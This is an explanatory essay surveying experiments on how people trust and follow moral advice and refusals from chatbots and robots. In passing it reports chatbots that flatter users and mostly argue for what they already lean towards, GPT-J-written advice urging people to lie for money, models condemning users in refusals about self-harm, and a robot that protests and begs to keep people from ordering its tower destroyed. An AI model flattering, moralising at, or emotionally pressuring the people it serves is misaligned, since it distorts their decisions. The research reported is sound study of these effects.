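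The account explains why AdviceAI's bad record did so little harm, since the final paragraph passed the check, and why absurd reasons about squirrels and aliens did so much. It also fits the footbridge results, because a one-line recommendation leaves little room for visible mistakes. Landes and colleagues find the habit acceptable for emails but worrying for moral questions, which they think people ought to work out for themselves.

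But the evidence for deference is weaker than the account suggests, because the version without reasons still contained one. Its neutral restatement of the facts included the offer of $300, which is obviously better than $200. A participant could have read the recommendation, thought about the extra money and decided that it mattered more than they had first allowed. They would then have changed their mind for a reason they understood, rather than deferring to the chatbot. The same applies to the footbridge question, which mentions the five people the push would save.

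The reasons meant to be good were also weak. One was that the uncle would see the broken promise as a smart financial move suited to "today's fast-paced market". Participants in the first experiment had given the selfish advice a low average score for quality, and the third experiment reused advice from that set. The third experiment therefore compared mediocre reasons with no reasons, and a consideration that had never occurred to the reader, such as the uncle having already sold his own computer, might have made much more difference.

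A better test of deference would use a dilemma in which the reason for the recommendation is hard to guess. If people still followed the recommendation without being given a reason, they could hardly have worked out the argument themselves.

### When a missing reason seems arbitrary

In these experiments, a missing reason did little harm, but a visibly bad one did a lot. The difference matters for perceived arbitrariness because "unexplained" and "badly justified" sound like similar complaints. One likely explanation is that people can supply their own reason when none is given, but not when they are given a bad one. A bad reason may also suggest that the adviser had no better one. Sentient laptops are an extreme case, though, and readers may have concluded that the program was broken. An ordinary bad argument might do much less harm.

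If people do supply missing reasons themselves, leaving a refusal unexplained should be harmless only when they can think of a reason for it. If a car refuses, without explanation, to drive to a racecourse, its passenger will be annoyed, but she can probably guess that the refusal has to do with the horses. An unexplained refusal to drive to any odd-numbered house would seem arbitrary at once, because she could not think of a reason for it.

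One recent experiment did find that verdicts without reasons were less persuasive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 trolley-type dilemmas. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers from an AI, from an AI that added a sentence or two of ethical justification, or from four actors on a video call who all agreed. The AI was actually a set of robotic-voice recordings played by a researcher. In 12 of the dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against common moral norms.

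The researchers report that people conformed more to the AI that gave reasons than to the one that gave none, a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations. The AI with reasons had about as much influence as the actors. In interviews, participants who heard bare verdicts often dismissed the AI. One called it "simply a soulless machine", and several thought it needed more training. Some who heard reasons credited it with a good knowledge of moral norms.

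The result is less certain because the measure of conformity is hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues counted people as conforming when their answers were close to a set of reference answers. They write that the reference answers came from the control group, but also that the AI's answers were the opposite of that group's. If both statements are true, answers close to the reference would show resistance to the AI. The interviews suggest that the researchers' interpretation is right, but the groups had only about 40 people each.

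If the finding holds, repetition could explain why it differs from the others. Participants in the footbridge and laptop experiments received one recommendation about the dilemma they were judging, while those in the Russian study heard a dozen objectionable verdicts in one sitting. People can easily overlook or excuse one strange recommendation, but after several they are likely to wonder what is wrong with the machine. A short justification would make the verdicts seem to follow from a common principle. AdviceAI's bad record does not directly contradict this, because its last piece of advice looked reasonable, whereas the unexplained verdicts in the Russian study kept looking wrong.

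### Real money, longer talks and machines that act

The laptop belonged to an invented person, and participants could respond to the uncle's case only by moving a slider. They could not argue with AdviceAI's recommendation or ask it follow-up questions, and no one lost $100 or had to explain anything to their family. The same small shifts may not appear when following advice requires a sacrifice, and a bare recommendation may not be enough when the listener can ask why.

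In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants had live conversations and a real chance of losing money. The chatbot, ChatGPT-5.5, explained its recommendations far more often than the human advisers did and supplied more facts about the charity. The lack of any detectable effect on donations is consistent with good reasons adding little, but this was a weak test of the chatbot's reasons. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the £97, it gave the whole sum to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested much smaller sums, apparently because it adapted to what each person wanted. If it had kept recommending £97, with or without reasons, it would have met much more disagreement.

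Reasons may matter more when people choose an adviser than when they respond to one. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people and then showed them three chatbots' replies to eight dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For a person who valued friendship over achievement, the replies were:

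| Recommendation | Reason given | Share of choices across all eight dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Go to the party | Keeping commitments is good for your reputation | 29% |
| Stay at home | A friendship lasts longer if you do not overextend yourself | 40% |

The most popular adviser appealed to the person's own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. Park and colleagues suggest that people like to hear an alternative in terms they already accept. However, this adviser was also the only one of the three to recommend staying at home, so it would have attracted anyone who wanted to stay at home or hear the other side, whatever reason it gave. A fourth adviser that recommended staying at home for the sake of the presentation would have helped to show whether the reason mattered. Sharing the person's reasons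 made no detectable difference between the two advisers that recommended the party, much as in the laptop experiment.

Participants were more wary of letting a chatbot act for them than of asking its advice. For six new tasks, including an apology and the screening of job candidates, they chose which of the three advisers, if any, they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. They rejected all three in 12 per cent of cases for consulting and 38 per cent for acting. The tasks were imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose by trusting a chatbot with them. People who held one of two competing values much more strongly than the other were more likely to refuse to consult any of the advisers.

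Another limit of the laptop experiment is that Landes and colleagues compared good, missing and absurd reasons only for selfish recommendations, partly because selfish advice had moved people further in the second experiment. Sellers who are told it is fine to take the extra $100 gain by agreeing, so they may not examine the argument closely. They would have a motive to ask for reasons, and to find fault with them, if they were told they ought to give up the $100.

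## Advice to be honest when lying pays

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested moral advice with real money at stake. Participants could earn more by lying about a die roll, and most first read advice urging them either to tell the truth or to lie. The advice to lie had more effect than the advice to be honest, whoever wrote it. This would be expected if people resist moral advice because it costs them money, but that is only one of several possible explanations.

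### Catching a group of liars

Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. A one earned 50p, a two £1, and so on up to £3 for a six. Everyone received a flat £1.20, and a random tenth of the participants also received this bonus.

Nobody could tell whether a person who reported a six had really rolled one, but a group's average can reveal lying. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, and in a group of 200, chance rarely moves the average by more than about 0.24. Participants who had read no advice reported an average of 3.99, so some of them must have lied.

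Many of the lies were modest. If every liar had claimed a six, about a third of all reports would have had to be sixes to produce the average of 3.99. Only 21 per cent were, so many liars must have claimed a four or a five. This fits a view that Leib and colleagues take from earlier research, that people will break a rule for profit as long as they can justify it.

### Eighty pieces of advice

The researchers first recruited 367 people to write advice. Some could earn £3 if a reader reported the true roll, and others if a reader reported a six. They were not allowed to mention this. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model with six billion parameters, on their texts to write more advice of each kind. GPT-J is primitive compared with current chatbots, but the researchers screened its texts and the human ones by the same rules, keeping only those that were coherent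 and gave clear advice. They then drew 20 of the remaining texts for each combination of author and message.

They divided 1,817 participants among nine groups. One group read no advice. The other eight read advice for or against honesty, written by either a person or GPT-J. Four of these groups knew which had written it, and the other four knew only that both were equally likely. The table gives the results for the groups that did not know.

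| Advice | Average report | Share of sixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 21% |
| Be honest, from GPT-J | 4.01 | 22% |
| Be honest, from a person | 3.93 | 19% |
| Lie, from GPT-J | 4.60 | 32% |
| Lie, from a person | 4.59 | 39% |
| *Expected if everyone is honest* | *3.50* | *17%* |

Advice to lie raised the average report by about 0.6, or 15 per cent. Over-reporting, measured from the honest average of 3.5, more than doubled. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect.

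Knowing that an algorithm had written the advice made no difference. Participants who knew that their advice to lie came from GPT-J reported 4.62 on average, against 4.60 for those who did not know. Participants who were not told guessed the author correctly 401 times out of 803, no better than chance. The honesty advice failed just as badly when a person had written it, so distrust of machines cannot explain why it failed.

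Perceived arbitrariness is also an unlikely explanation, because few moral rules are more familiar or easier to justify than telling the truth. The people who wrote the honesty advice and those who wrote the advice to lie both stood to earn money if readers followed their advice, but readers did not know this.

### How far reports could move

Honesty advice had less room to change the average than advice to lie. With no advice the average was 3.99, so honesty advice could lower it by only 0.49 before the whole group was honest. Advice to lie could raise it by 2.01 before everyone claimed a six, and it achieved about 30 per cent of that rise. If honesty advice had achieved the same share of its possible effect, the average would have fallen by 0.15. The experiment could easily have failed to detect such a fall, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of GPT-J's honesty advice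 runs from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.31.

The advice to lie therefore changed more reports, but honesty advice may still have worked on some of the people who were inclined to lie. In the laptop experiments, selfish advice likewise moved judgements further than altruistic advice did, but people tended to favour the uncle to begin with, so they had further to move in the selfish direction. In the footbridge results, nearly all of the effect apparently came from advice to push the man, even though nobody profits from pushing him. A larger effect from one kind of advice is therefore weak evidence that people were protecting their own interests.

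The sacrifice was also tiny. An honest participant could expect £1.75 if drawn for payment, compared with £3 for claiming a six. The researchers drew only one in ten participants, so honesty cost about 12.5p on average. A self-driving car programmed to sacrifice its passengers, or to make a racegoer waste her ticket, imposes a larger loss. With so little money at stake, people who ignore advice to be honest may not be weighing the cost at all. They may think that a small lie to a research team does no harm.

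### Advice as an excuse

Leib and colleagues think participants used the advice to lie as a justification for taking the money. After reporting their rolls, participants rated how justifiable it was to report a number higher than the true one. Among those who knew who had written their advice, the average rating was 41 out of 100 after advice to lie and 28 after advice to be honest. Those who had read advice to lie also thought lying was more common (76 against 67). Participants who saw lying as more justifiable or more common reported higher rolls.

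Participants held themselves mostly responsible. On a scale from 0 (the participant was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was), the average answer was about 28, with no real difference between GPT-J and human advisers. This rating did not predict how high a roll people reported. If the advice served as an excuse, it probably did so more by making lying seem common than by shifting blame to the adviser. However, participants gave all these ratings after they had reported their rolls, and those who had just lied had a motive to find lying acceptable.

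The advice to lie may also have worked because it told participants something new. People already know that honesty is right, so a reminder adds little. Participants who had not thought of lying, or had thought of it and felt uneasy, learned from the advice that somebody else considered it sensible. The researchers also passed on the advice in their instructions, which may have suggested that they did not mind lying.

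### Whether other people accept the excuse

An excuse is more useful if other people accept it. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested whether people accept advice as an excuse by letting them pay to punish someone else's selfish choice. The options were to keep 100 points, worth £4, or to keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some of those choosing had first read advice for one option or the other, written by a person or by GPT-4.

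A representative sample of 633 Americans then evaluated the choices. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. Evaluators knew which option the advice had favoured and whether a person or an AI had written it, but they did not read the advice itself.

| What the selfish decision-maker had read | Average points spent on punishment |
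|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from GPT-4 | 4.33 |
| Advice to share from a person | 6.21 |
| Advice to share from GPT-4 | 6.03 |

Selfish advice was a weak excuse that reduced the punishment by only about a fifth, and it worked as well from GPT-4 as from a person. Selfishness remained profitable even for people who had ignored advice to share. They kept about 82 points on average after the punishment, compared with the 60 they would have had from sharing.

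Part of the leniency was for following advice of any kind. Evaluators also punished people slightly more for sharing after selfish advice than for sharing after advice to share. That gap was only 0.5 points, compared with 1.8 points for selfish choices, so compliance alone does not explain the leniency.

When someone had followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned slightly more of the responsibility to a human adviser than to GPT-4 (38 against 36 on a scale from 0 to 100), but they did not punish people who followed GPT-4 more than people who followed a human. Leib and colleagues suggest that evaluators may have been unwilling to pay to punish over such a small difference in blame, or may have been thinking only about the person they were punishing.

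These results also suggest that people might follow unwelcome moral advice to avoid disapproval, since ignoring advice to share made a selfish choice look worse. The die-rollers did not have this reason to follow the advice, because nobody could know whether they had ignored it. In the punishment experiment, decision-makers knew that others would see both the advice and their choice, but there were only 60 of them, and the researchers collected their choices only to give the punishments real consequences.

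### Newer chatbots

Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the original die-roll data and got the same results, which also held under other statistical methods. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but the reanalysis did not test new participants or a newer AI model.

In their donation experiment, Maier and colleagues used a far more capable chatbot but did not tell it to argue for generosity. Advisers who named a sum typically suggested more than the average donation, yet people who received advice gave no more than people who received none. Participants also rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. People looking for permission would be expected to do this, but most people like being agreed with whether or not money is involved.

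The source of the advice may matter more when the advice asks for generosity. Maier and colleagues cite experiments by Babin and Chauhan (2026) in which people behaved more generously in economic games after advice from a human than after advice from an AI. The die-roll experiment had little chance of showing whether human advisers are better at persuading people to make a sacrifice, because neither source made people more honest.

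*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that people want permission. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, which included sharing money with another person and contributing to a common fund. They first said which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it.

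The chatbot tended to flatter users and agree with them, and it gave 63 per cent more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after the conversations, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The effect was not detectably different for moral decisions. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the conversations to push people further the way they already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery.

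However, the gap between the two camps could have narrowed in two ways. People who leaned towards keeping the money may have become more generous, which would count against the licence explanation, or people who leaned towards giving may have found reasons to keep more, which would support it. The size of the gap is not enough to tell which happened.

A second result is easier to interpret. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to be even more agreeable, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. If they had mainly wanted approval for their inclinations, they should have preferred it. But this result combines all the tasks, and someone choosing an investment needs moral permission less than someone deciding whether to share.

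### What would count against the licence explanation

One explanation is that people accept advice that permits what they already want and resist advice to give something up. This fits the die-roll results, but so do the simpler explanations that there was little room for the advice to increase honesty, or that people already knew what it said.

Experiments on delegation, in which one party reports a die roll on another's behalf, also give mixed results. According to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, about half of the people acting for someone else reported honestly, even though they were told to cheat and would earn money by obeying. But people cheated more when an AI did the reporting for them. Scientific American quotes one participant who asked for the right thing to be done, then added, "But if I could earn a bit more I would not be too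 sad."

Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same honesty advice and varying how much they can earn by lying. Some groups would be paid 1p extra for each higher number they report on the die, others 50p and others £5. If people resist the advice because honesty loses them money, it should work best when lying earns almost nothing. If it fails equally at every payment level, the lost money is not the reason. The task would need to tempt many people to lie even for small sums, or there would again be too little lying for the advice to reduce.

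Another experiment could test whether advice to lie works because it gives people permission or because they profit from lying. Some participants would read advice to lie when the extra money goes to a stranger instead of to them. If they followed it as readily as advice to lie for themselves, self-interest would be a poor explanation of why the advice works. Researchers could also test a new and persuasive reason to be honest, such as telling participants that the bonuses come out of a student's research budget. If this worked where a familiar reminder did not, with the same money at stake, the original honesty advice may have failed because it told people nothing new, and people would be more willing to make a sacrifice than the die-roll results suggest.

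## Distrust of machines that recommend sacrificing one person for many

In the footbridge and die-roll experiments, people followed a machine's advice nearly as readily as a person's. But people are much less accepting of machines when researchers ask them directly what part machines should play in moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with almost 3,000 people recruited online. Most of the studies compared a human and a machine making the same decision.

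### Machines that decide

Participants typically read about one decision-maker, human or machine, and rated how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
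| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The gap ranged from 0.6 standard deviations for the successful surgery to 1.6 for driving and parole, and even the smallest was substantial. A good outcome did not remove it. When the drone strike killed the terrorist and only slightly injured some bystanders, participants found both the human and the machine more acceptable, but the gap stayed about the same. The driving result is harder to interpret because human drivers already make these choices, so participants may have been approving of what was familiar.

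Bigman and Gray attribute this distrust to a belief that moral decisions require a mind that can both think and feel. Participants rated the parole computer at 2.73 out of 5 for abilities such as planning and thinking things through, compared with 3.88 for a human committee. For the ability to feel things such as pain, fear and compassion, they rated the computer at 1.20 and the committee at 3.70. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in acceptability. However, someone who already dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may rate its mind lower for that reason.

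One study tried to change people's beliefs about a machine's feelings. Participants heard a hospital computer that either spoke in a flat voice or spoke expressively and claimed to have emotions. They credited the expressive computer with more feeling (1.95 against 1.14 out of 5), but they did not find it significantly more acceptable as a decision-maker (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suspect that the emotional computer unsettled people. The perceived feeling may also have been too slight to matter.

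Most participants chose a computer over a doctor when they could compare the two and the computer had the better record. When both had a 75 per cent success rate, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 per cent, 72 per cent chose it. But when separate groups each rated only one decision-maker, the higher success rate made no detectable difference.

Nobody is free to ignore a machine that makes the decision itself, so these results are weak evidence about how people respond to advice. One small study did offer advice as an option. Of 100 participants, 4 wanted the computer to decide about the surgery, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation. Most participants were therefore willing to let the computer advise, at least on a question that is partly about medical odds.

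The aversion may also depend on what the machine decides. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes work by Laakasuo suggesting that people may find disobedience for the sake of a patient's autonomy more acceptable from a robot than from a human.

### The same advice under two labels

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) studied how people respond to moral advice. They ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in Britain. The first two, with about 1,000 people each, compared human and AI advisers who gave identical advice.

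Each participant judged two dilemmas, each with advice from a different adviser. The advisers were either both human experts or both AI systems. One gave utilitarian advice, which favours the best total outcome, and the other gave advice based on duties. In the first study, all the dilemmas were about killing. In some, the death was the means of saving others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers will not find the people hiding in a cellar. In others, it was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from six patients into a room with one soldier. The utilitarian adviser appealed to the greater good, and the other said that "killing people is just wrong".

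The second study kept the dilemmas about killing as a means and added two about helping. In one, an engineer could spend a week building houses for charity or keep her lonely, housebound mother company.

Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones in both studies. The paper's test statistics imply a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations when each person's two ratings are averaged, well below most of the gaps that Bigman and Gray found for machines that make the decision themselves. The gap was slightly larger, about 0.5, for willingness to trust the adviser on other issues. Participants also said they would blame someone a little more for following an AI's advice than for following the same advice from a human. The evaluators who paid to punish selfish choices made no such distinction, so this extra blame may disappear when blaming someone costs money.

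Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less when one person's death was the means of saving others, but more when it was a side effect. Their own judgements followed the same pattern, with 70 per cent favouring the sacrifice when the death was a side effect and 42 per cent when it was the means. Much of the apparent distrust of utilitarian advisers could therefore be disagreement with their advice.

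To check this, Myers and Everett took into account how much each participant agreed with the advice. The table shows the estimated effects on trust, in standard deviations. These estimates are approximate because the effects depend on one another.

| Dilemmas | Human adviser instead of AI | Duty-based advice instead of utilitarian | Each standard deviation of agreement with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
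| Killing as a side effect | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Killing as a means, first study | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Killing as a means, second study | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Helping strangers or those close by | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.49 |

Agreement with the advice mattered most for trust. Someone who strongly agreed and someone who strongly disagreed were roughly three standard deviations apart in agreement, so their trust would differ by about one and a half standard deviations or more. The AI label mattered less but lowered trust in every type of dilemma. The remaining penalty for utilitarian advice was small, and it disappeared for the dilemmas about helping.

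The penalty for utilitarian advice was also no larger for machines. In the second study's dilemmas about killing, once the researchers had accounted for agreement with the advice, utilitarian advice damaged trust in human advisers more than trust in AI ones. The University of Kent's announcement, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, obscures this by reporting that people distrust AI advisers "particularly when AI systems base their advice on utilitarian principles". People trusted utilitarian AI least because it lost trust both for being AI and for giving utilitarian advice, not because they held machines to a stricter standard.

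### Right by luck

Participants also said whether they expected the adviser to share their view on a different moral problem. Those who had agreed with a human adviser tended to expect further agreement. Those who had agreed with an AI expected to disagree with it more often than with a human who had given the same advice. The effect was small but appeared in both studies (0.10 in the first and 0.19 in the second, in standardised units). Myers and Everett conclude that people treat good advice from an AI as something of a fluke.

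Advice seems arbitrary when it could as easily have been different. If people believe that an AI reaches its moral views more or less at random, one sensible answer should do little to reassure them, because it could be a fluke. Myers and Everett used their last two studies to find out whether people see AI this way or expect it to apply a principle they dislike.

In the larger of the two, 377 participants read about James, whom an armed man orders to kill a random colleague or see a bomb kill five others. The researchers then changed the story in two ways. In one version James became Julie, which should make no moral difference. In another, the bomb threatened about 1,000 people instead of five, which might. Participants saw how four advisers answered all three versions:

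- One always recommended the killing.
- One always rejected it.
- One rejected it until 1,000 lives were at stake.
- One rejected it for James but recommended it for Julie.

Participants most trusted the adviser that always rejected the killing and least trusted the one that changed its answer for Julie. They agreed least with the adviser that always recommended killing, yet they trusted it more than the one whose answer depended on a name. In this case, seeming arbitrary damaged trust more than giving advice that people thought was wrong.

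This is more direct evidence about visible inconsistency than the 2022 ChatGPT experiment, in which each participant read only one answer. However, the researchers showed the advisers' answers side by side, and chatbot users rarely see answers presented that way. They also measured trust but not whether anyone's judgement changed. Participants rated their trust before learning that any of the advisers might be an AI, so the results show a dislike of inconsistent advisers in general.

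Participants also trusted an adviser who always rejected the killing more than one who made a reasonable exception to save 1,000 lives, though they agreed with both about equally. An AI that judges each case on its merits, as a thoughtful person would, may therefore lose trust unless it can explain why its advice changed.

Afterwards, participants guessed which adviser was most likely to be an AI. Almost half (48.5 per cent) picked the one that always recommended the killing, about twice the rate expected from random guessing. In a smaller study without that option, participants thought the adviser whose answer changed for no good reason was the most likely to be an AI. So when both kinds of adviser were available, people expected a machine to be rigidly utilitarian more than they expected it to be erratic. Participants in the second labelling study had also expected machines to be utilitarian,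 since duty-based advice surprised them more from an AI than from a human.

That expectation could also explain the fluke result. Someone who would divert the gas but would not smother the baby agrees with a strict utilitarian only some of the time. If she assumes that the AI is strictly utilitarian, she can think it predictable and welcome its advice about the gas, but still expect to find its next recommendation appalling.

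### Twelve countries

These results all come from Britain, but people in other countries also distrust AI advisers. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. This could mean that the gap in trust between human and AI advisers was wider for utilitarian advice, which would differ from the British results. It could also mean that people trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, which would match the British results.

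Despite their lower trust, participants tended to move their moral judgements towards the AI's advice, much as readers of AdviceAI's paragraphs about the laptop did. Their judgements moved more when the advice was based on duties.

In the footbridge experiments, by contrast, the utilitarian advice apparently had nearly all the effect, because few people favoured pushing the man beforehand. Most people start on the utilitarian side in dilemmas like the one about the gas, so duty-based advice can change more people's minds.

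The number of people who initially favour each side is probably not the whole explanation. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff recorded people's first decisions, gave them advice from an AI or a human, and asked them to decide again. When the advice opposed their first decision, people were especially likely to change their minds if they had chosen the utilitarian option in a dilemma about sacrificing someone. Because this comparison looks at people who had already taken a side, it does not depend on how many chose each one. AI and human advice had similar effects. Myers and Everett cite earlier work by Bostyn and Roets, who found that people conformed to majorities with duty-based views but not to utilitarian ones. Duty-based advice therefore seems to sway people whether or not it comes from a machine.

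An average across 12 countries can hide large differences between them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a separate comparison of people in India and in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Indian participants had more confidence in the abilities of human experts, while OECD participants had more confidence in those of AI. Yet neither group showed much preference for advice from one or the other.

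Trust also depends on more than confidence in a machine's ability. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, distinguish whether an AI system works from whether it is good. Someone can think a computer predicts who will survive an operation better than any doctor can, and still not want its opinion on who deserves one.

### Ratings without labels

People may prefer a machine's moral judgement to a human one when they do not know that a machine wrote it. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked GPT-4 and 68 university students why ten actions were or were not wrong. The actions included robbing a man at gunpoint, shooting a dog and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers chose the best student answer for each action but used GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults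 compared the answers in pairs without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational than the student's, and agreed with them more, but saw no clear difference in compassion. The preference was consistent but modest. On trustworthiness, the average participant favoured GPT-4 in only about one and a half more of the ten pairs than they favoured the student.

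The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them which one. They were right 71 per cent of the time on average. Aharoni told Dolan that people could recognise the AI "because it was too good" (*AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, 2024). Participants themselves most often mentioned word choice and length, and GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer.

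The same participants had just preferred GPT-4's answers, but they were not keen to ask an AI for moral advice. Their opinion of AI in general was evidently not based on the answers they had judged. They rated their willingness to ask at 2.38 on a scale where 1 meant "not at all" and 3 meant "somewhat". They also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer would ever surpass humans in moral intelligence.

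Author labels explain part of the contrast with the British studies. Myers and Everett measured the reputation of machines by attributing the same text to different authors, whereas Aharoni and colleagues measured the quality of the writing by comparing different texts without naming their authors. The findings are compatible because a machine can write better answers than people do and still have a worse reputation.

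Another difference is that GPT-4 was compared with undergraduates, while the human advisers in the British studies were presented as experts with extensive training. Some of the apparent distrust of machines may be respect for human expertise, and labelling the human adviser "a stranger on the internet" might have narrowed or reversed the gap.

The content of GPT-4's judgements mattered as well. Hardly anyone defends armed robbery, so GPT-4 could condemn it without siding with either utilitarianism or duty. Participants in the American study never had to judge whether an author who would smother a baby was trustworthy. If GPT-4 had recommended smothering one, they would probably have trusted it less, even without knowing it was a machine.

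These differences do not explain every result. Participants in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues knew when they were talking to a chatbot, yet they trusted it more than a human adviser. The gap was about twice as large as the one in the British studies, where participants trusted humans more. Labelling advice as coming from an AI can evidently lower trust in a paragraph from an unfamiliar machine, but people can still prefer a chatbot that is helpful and mostly agrees with them.

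### An AI that refuses to sacrifice anyone

In the British studies, participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones even when both gave duty-based advice, such as that killing is wrong. The gap was no narrower than for utilitarian advice. This suggests that expecting AI advisers to be utilitarian is not the only reason people distrust them, since people should then trust an AI that says killing is wrong as much as a human who says the same.

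One duty-based answer may not overcome the expectation, especially if people regard it as a fluke. An AI that gave such answers for months might do better. Until someone tests this, the part of the distrust that comes from the AI label looks like a reaction to machines, which could include the belief that they cannot feel. This part is modest, and good writing or a pleasant conversation can outweigh it.

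People resist utilitarian advice mostly because they disagree with it, and they resist it from human advisers too. A company that trained its chatbot to reject sacrificing one person for many would probably gain trust among people who also reject such sacrifices and lose it among people who accept them. But trust is a poor guide to which advice is right. Myers and Everett warn that developers who want people to trust their systems may keep them from giving utilitarian advice even where it is justified.

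People's expectation that machines will be utilitarian may also be useful. A doctor may avoid proposing to move a ventilator from one patient to another with a better chance of survival, for fear of seeming callous to colleagues. An AI could raise the option with less risk of disapproval, and the doctors could then debate whether it was right.

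## Robots and chatbots that refuse instructions

A refusal is harder to ignore than advice, because the person has to find another way to do the task or give it up. People tolerate many refusals from machines, such as when a printer will not start without paper. Roboticists have tried to explain why refusals on moral grounds are harder to accept.

### Five grounds for saying no

Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, argue that robots need to be able to reject commands if they are to work well with people. Teammates rarely give each other complete instructions, and an objection is often how they discover a misunderstanding. The paper lists five things a robot should check before it accepts a command, and each can be a ground for rejecting it:

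- Knowledge: the robot does not know how to do the task.
- Capacity: it is physically unable to do it.
- Timing: it is busy with something more important.
- Role: the person has no authority to give the order, or the task is not part of the robot's job. A care-home robot should not follow a stranger down the street because he told it to.
- Permissibility: the action would break a moral or social norm. Driving off a cliff, for example, would needlessly destroy a machine that may belong to someone else.

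Hardly anyone objects when a robot refuses an instruction because it lacks the skill, strength or time to carry it out. Refusals cause more unease when the reason is the robot's role or whether the act is permissible, because the robot could obey but does not.

*Scientific American*'s "Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us 'No'" describes a small humanoid robot that Briggs and his colleague Scheutz programmed with these checks. When a person told the robot to walk off the edge of a table, it objected that there was nothing ahead to support it. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that this was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and repeated the order, and the robot stepped off the table into the person's arms. The promise was enough because the robot's only objection was the danger of a fall. Moral objections are often harder to remove. The racegoer could tell her car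 that the horses are well looked after, but if the car objects to racing as such, no fact about the horses will persuade it to take her to the course.

A moral refusal also reflects on the person who gave the order, whereas a robot's inability to lift a box does not. Briggs and colleagues explain this with the concept of face, the public self-image that people try to protect. Face includes freedom from interference, which any refusal may threaten. It also includes the wish for others to approve of what one wants, which a moral refusal threatens as well.

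Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, describe the same difference in terms of blame. A chatbot that says it is unable to help blames itself, one that cites company policy blames the company, and one that calls the request unethical blames the user. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the models declined 77 per cent of the time. They gave an ethical reason in 70 per cent of these refusals, gave no reason in 23 per cent, cited policy in 6 per cent and cited inability in 1 per cent.

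Refusals have also become less apologetic. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of refusals, but those from early 2026 apologised in at most 4 per cent. Many of the requests were for help with serious crimes, where few people would want an apology. But the models also condemned the request in around 40 per cent of refusals about suicide and self-harm, where the user may already feel ashamed. Li and colleagues analysed only what the models wrote, so their results do not show how users would have reacted.

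### A robot that pleaded for its tower

People sometimes give way when a robot objects. In an experiment by Briggs and Scheutz, participants had to tell a small robot to knock down three towers of aluminium cans. As each participant arrived, the robot was finishing the red tower and said it was proud of its work. It obeyed every order from one group, but with the other it protested when told to knock down the red tower, first by pointing out that it had just built it and then by saying how hard it had worked. If ordered a third time, it knelt, made a sobbing noise and begged, but it obeyed a fourth order.

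Everyone in the group without protests had the robot knock down the red tower. When the robot protested, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. Briggs and colleagues report that protests also dissuaded people in later experiments, including when the robot had not built the tower, did not look human, or communicated in text instead of speech.

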